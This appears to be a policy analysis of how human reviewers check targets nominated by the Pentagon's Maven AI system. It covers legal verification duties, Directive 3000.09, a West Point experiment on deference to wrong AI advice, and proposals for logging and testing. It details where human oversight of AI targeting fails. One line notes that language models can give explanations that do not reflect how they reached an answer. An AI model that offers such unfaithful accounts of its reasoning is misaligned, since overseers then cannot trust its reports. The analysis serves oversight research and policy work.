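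## Whether a human reviewer catches a wrong target

Screening and testing will miss some errors in Maven's data and models, so the Pentagon relies on people to reject the wrong targets that result. An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point suggests that future officers resist bad AI advice fairly well when they can see the error for themselves. Reviewers are much less likely to catch a wrong target when the record they would check it against is also wrong, as it was at Minab.

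### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty binding on all states. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. This presumption did not help at Minab because the available information included an old military label.

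Governments generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer can therefore check less when the target is a launcher that may drive away in minutes than when it is a factory that has been on a list for weeks. Better software probably raises the standard. If a program can compare a target with last week's satellite image in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible. But the treaty sets no minimum time for a review, and it does not expressly require the reviewer to consult a source other than the one used to nominate the target.

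### Why Maven falls outside the weapons directive

The Pentagon's main policy on AI and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original version in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and it defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. It requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

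The directive provides a review process for weapons that choose their own targets, so it can't require a person to approve each one. The official position that people select all targets therefore goes further than the directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

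Maven is not an autonomous weapon by this definition, because an officer approves the target and a separate aircraft or ship attacks it. IAPS argues that the directive therefore doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. IAPS attributes this omission to a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgment because it doesn't carry out the strike. In the example of the radar site on the headland, the second officer decides whether to validate one target, but software has already influenced which of thousands of sites the officer sees and which records appear beside it.

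CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of autonomous weapons to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would not cover Maven as US forces say they used it in Iran, with a person intervening before each strike. The paper also suggests covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include Maven but perhaps also the software that sends bombs to an airfield. A better test for decision support might be whether the software nominates or ranks targets for people to approve. The Pentagon could add rules for such software without calling it a weapon, which would avoid much of the argument over what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on the term's meaning.

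President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have changed its rules without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The memorandum's public text makes commanders accountable for obeying the law and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it does not specify how thoroughly anyone must review a target.

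### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how 236 West Point cadets responded to advice on identifying aircraft, and compared them with 702 members of the public. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

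Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each. In eight of the nine conditions, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

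The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
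| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 percent figure for cadets covers all trials, including those in which the AI was right, while the 8.3 percent figure covers only trials in which it was wrong. About half the advice was wrong by design, so the cadets' 20 mistakes occurred in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, a rate of 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18.0 percent for the public. The published rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, based on 870 trials with wrong advice. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4.4 and 12.1 percent.

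The figures of about 45 percent for rejecting correct advice are misleading because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. The 229 trials counted as rejections therefore almost certainly include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets would have rejected correct advice in 89 percent of the roughly 258 trials that offered it. The design would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice for the cadets, close to the 516 analysed, so the researchers cannot have removed the many trials in which the cadet and the AI initially agreed.

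A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice. On that assumption, cadets would have disagreed with correct advice in about 59 trials and rejected it in about 30 of those, or half. The same method gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent for the public. These numbers are only approximate, because first answers were probably less accurate than during practice, which had no time limit. They suggest that the cadets may have been less prone to algorithm aversion than the public, whereas the published comparison found no difference.

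The same method of counting makes the results for wrong advice look better than they were. A cadet who had independently made the AI's mistake and kept that answer was counted as having rejected the advice. Since 77 percent of first answers were right, about 59 of the 258 trials with wrong advice would have been counted this way. Together with the 20 trials in which the cadet switched to the wrong answer, about 31 percent of these trials would have ended in a wrong answer. The 8.3 percent therefore measures how often wrong advice changed a cadet's answer, not the share of wrong identifications that a reviewer would let through.

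### What explains the cadets' advantage

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training may explain the difference, though they say establishing the cause was beyond their study. The AI part of this explanation has little support in their own model, where a participant's background in AI did not detectably affect the chance of following wrong advice. The cadets may have been more motivated, or the academy may select people who are good at such tasks. The public also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

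Another possible reason is that members of the public were doing little better than guessing. They scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, where there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an apparently trained system. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly.

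The experiment also probably did not measure a special deference to machines. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with a human analyst's, and the two rates were similarly close among the public. The adviser's description made more difference to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but doing so would make Maven's reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes when it had received false data.

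The cadets were students looking at simple pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Unlike many of Maven's users, they could also see the correct answer in the picture and had to commit to their own answer before receiving advice. An officer who opens Maven and finds a yellow box already drawn around a mast sees the software's answer before forming their own. Requiring reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the software's label would be an easy way to give them the cadets' second advantage, at least for images.

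The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. A reviewer makes an error of omission by assuming that a building without a blue box around it is not on the no-strike list, and that somebody must have checked the list. The cadets' results do not indicate how often they would make this kind of error.

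### How many wrong targets would get through

The effect of a review depends heavily on where the errors come from. If software recommended 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers followed 8.3 percent of the wrong recommendations, about one wrong target would get through. If reviewers also made their own mistakes at the rate estimated above, the total would be about three. The 1,000, the 10 and the 8.3 percent are all assumptions, since nobody has published Maven's error rate and the 8.3 percent comes from the cadets.

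If the errors are in a record that both the software and the reviewer use, the reviewer will find that the recommendation matches the record and approve it. All ten wrong targets may get through, however careful the reviewer is.

| Source of the ten errors (assumed) | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| All visible to the reviewer | about 1 |
| Six visible, four in the shared record | 4 or 5 |
| All in the shared record | up to 10 |

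In the mixed case, training that halved how often reviewers follow visible errors would prevent only about 0.25 wrong strikes on average. Giving reviewers a recent image or a public map for the other four wrong targets could prevent most of those strikes. A second reviewer working independently would help greatly with visible errors, but would add almost nothing if both reviewers read the same false record.

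### Training or time

Kahn and colleagues conclude that, with training and habituation, people can use military AI safely and effectively. One of them, Michael Horowitz, was the Pentagon official responsible for updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, and another works at West Point. These ties give the researchers some reason to expect military training and policy to work well, though they don't undermine the data.

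IAPS is more pessimistic. It argues that people cannot easily verify the recommendations of decision support systems under time pressure, and that the software has already narrowed the choices before a person sees them. On this view, an officer can approve every target while exercising very little judgment. Staff who rarely make complex assessments themselves may also lose the ability to do so.

The cadets usually resisted wrong advice even though they had only seconds to look at each aircraft, which suggests that a quick review can still catch errors. But they only had to compare three shapes with a guide. Finding out whether a building is still part of a naval base might take five minutes. A reviewer making 80 decisions an hour has 45 seconds for each, and can only trust the record. Officers can be trained to want the longer check, but they can't do it unless commanders give them the time.

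Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected fighters in Gaza, is a common example of human review that is only a formality. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, Lavender is a poor example of operators deferring to a machine, but it is still concerning, because when a commander sets a low threshold, even a perfectly trained operator who follows the procedure will approve the resulting errors.

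Attention may also fall as software improves. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites an argument by philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. In their own experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time. If Maven were wrong once in 100 recommendations, someone reviewing 80 an hour would see an error only about every 75 minutes. The cadets' rate of 8.3 percent could therefore underestimate the rate for such work.

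More reliable software can lead to fewer wrong strikes even if it makes reviewers less attentive. Suppose an improvement cuts the software's errors from ten to two, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 8 to 30 percent. The number of errors that get through falls, on average, from 0.8 to 0.6. If reviewers missed 50 percent, it would rise to 1. Nobody has published the figures that would show which case is closer to Maven's.

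Making reviewers more suspicious also carries risks. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A reviewer trained to distrust Maven might similarly dismiss a correct warning that a building was a school.

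Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and this is true even within Maven. A reviewer can check a computer-vision label by looking at the picture, but checking a language model's summary means reading the documents, which takes up much of the time the summary saved. Pfaff also distinguishes questions with a right answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, from predictions of what an enemy intends. Nobody can verify such a prediction when deciding on a strike, so a system's good record of identifying tanks is a poor reason to trust its predictions of intent.

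### Proposals for better review

IAPS wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and people would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would also keep logs and conduct a legal review of the software.

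Making one person accountable would make it harder for several agencies to assume that another had checked, as may have happened with the Minab entry. But it could also leave a junior officer to take the blame for a record that somebody else failed to update. The accountable person would need access to independent evidence and the authority to delay a strike. Reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages, for five minutes each time, would take 250 hours of work. If all three reviews relied on the same record, the last two would be largely wasted. Requiring a different source at each stage would be better.

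The proposed logs look more useful. CENTCOM could not establish whether algorithms had contributed to a fatal strike in Iraq in 2024, and a record of the software's recommendations would normally show whether they had. IAPS also wants purchasing rules that require models to produce a faithful, readable account of their reasoning. Faithfulness is hard to guarantee because a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link from each claim to the original document and its date would be easier to check than the model's account of its reasoning.

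Probasco and colleagues, most of them at CSET, recommend that before relying on a system, commanders ask which tasks it is for, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how operators understand its outputs. For example, a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. The first question is harder to answer for language models, because an officer can ask one to do almost anything, including tasks nobody has tested. Purchasing officials could turn this advice into a rule by requiring suppliers to list the tasks they have tested, with the error rate for each. If it remains a checklist, commanders are likely to pay less attention to it when a war is about to start.

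IAPS proposes training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. Including commanders seems particularly important because CNN's sources blamed senior commanders for bypassing the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations within 120 days. A course could teach staff how each kind of error arises, but the West Point results are weak evidence that knowledge of AI by itself reduces mistakes. Practice on realistic wrong targets would probably reduce them more.

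Pfaff proposes judging people, software, data and procedures as one system, by how well they work together in a particular environment. His commentary sets no passing threshold, so a buyer could not use it as it stands. But the Pentagon could test the combination by planting wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many reach final approval. Some should have errors that are visible in the image, and others should have a false record, so that the test shows which kind of error the staff miss. The exercise should also include unusual but valid targets, since a team could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything.

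The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that would turn the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgment, which should cover Maven, but would not define the phrase. It would therefore settle few disputes about whether a 45-second review is enough.

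Other parts of the draft are more concrete. Liang reports that the Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and that the systems covered by the draft would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Another provision calls for a study of whether AI use is eroding soldiers' essential skills. The House committee's version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and gives it more discretion.

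These provisions had apparently not become law by about October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such safeguards in the bill. If the tracking requirement survives and covers decision support, the Pentagon could use the recorded near misses to count the wrong targets that reviewers caught. To estimate how many they missed, it would also need battle damage assessments that establish what each building was, even when nobody has complained about the strike.
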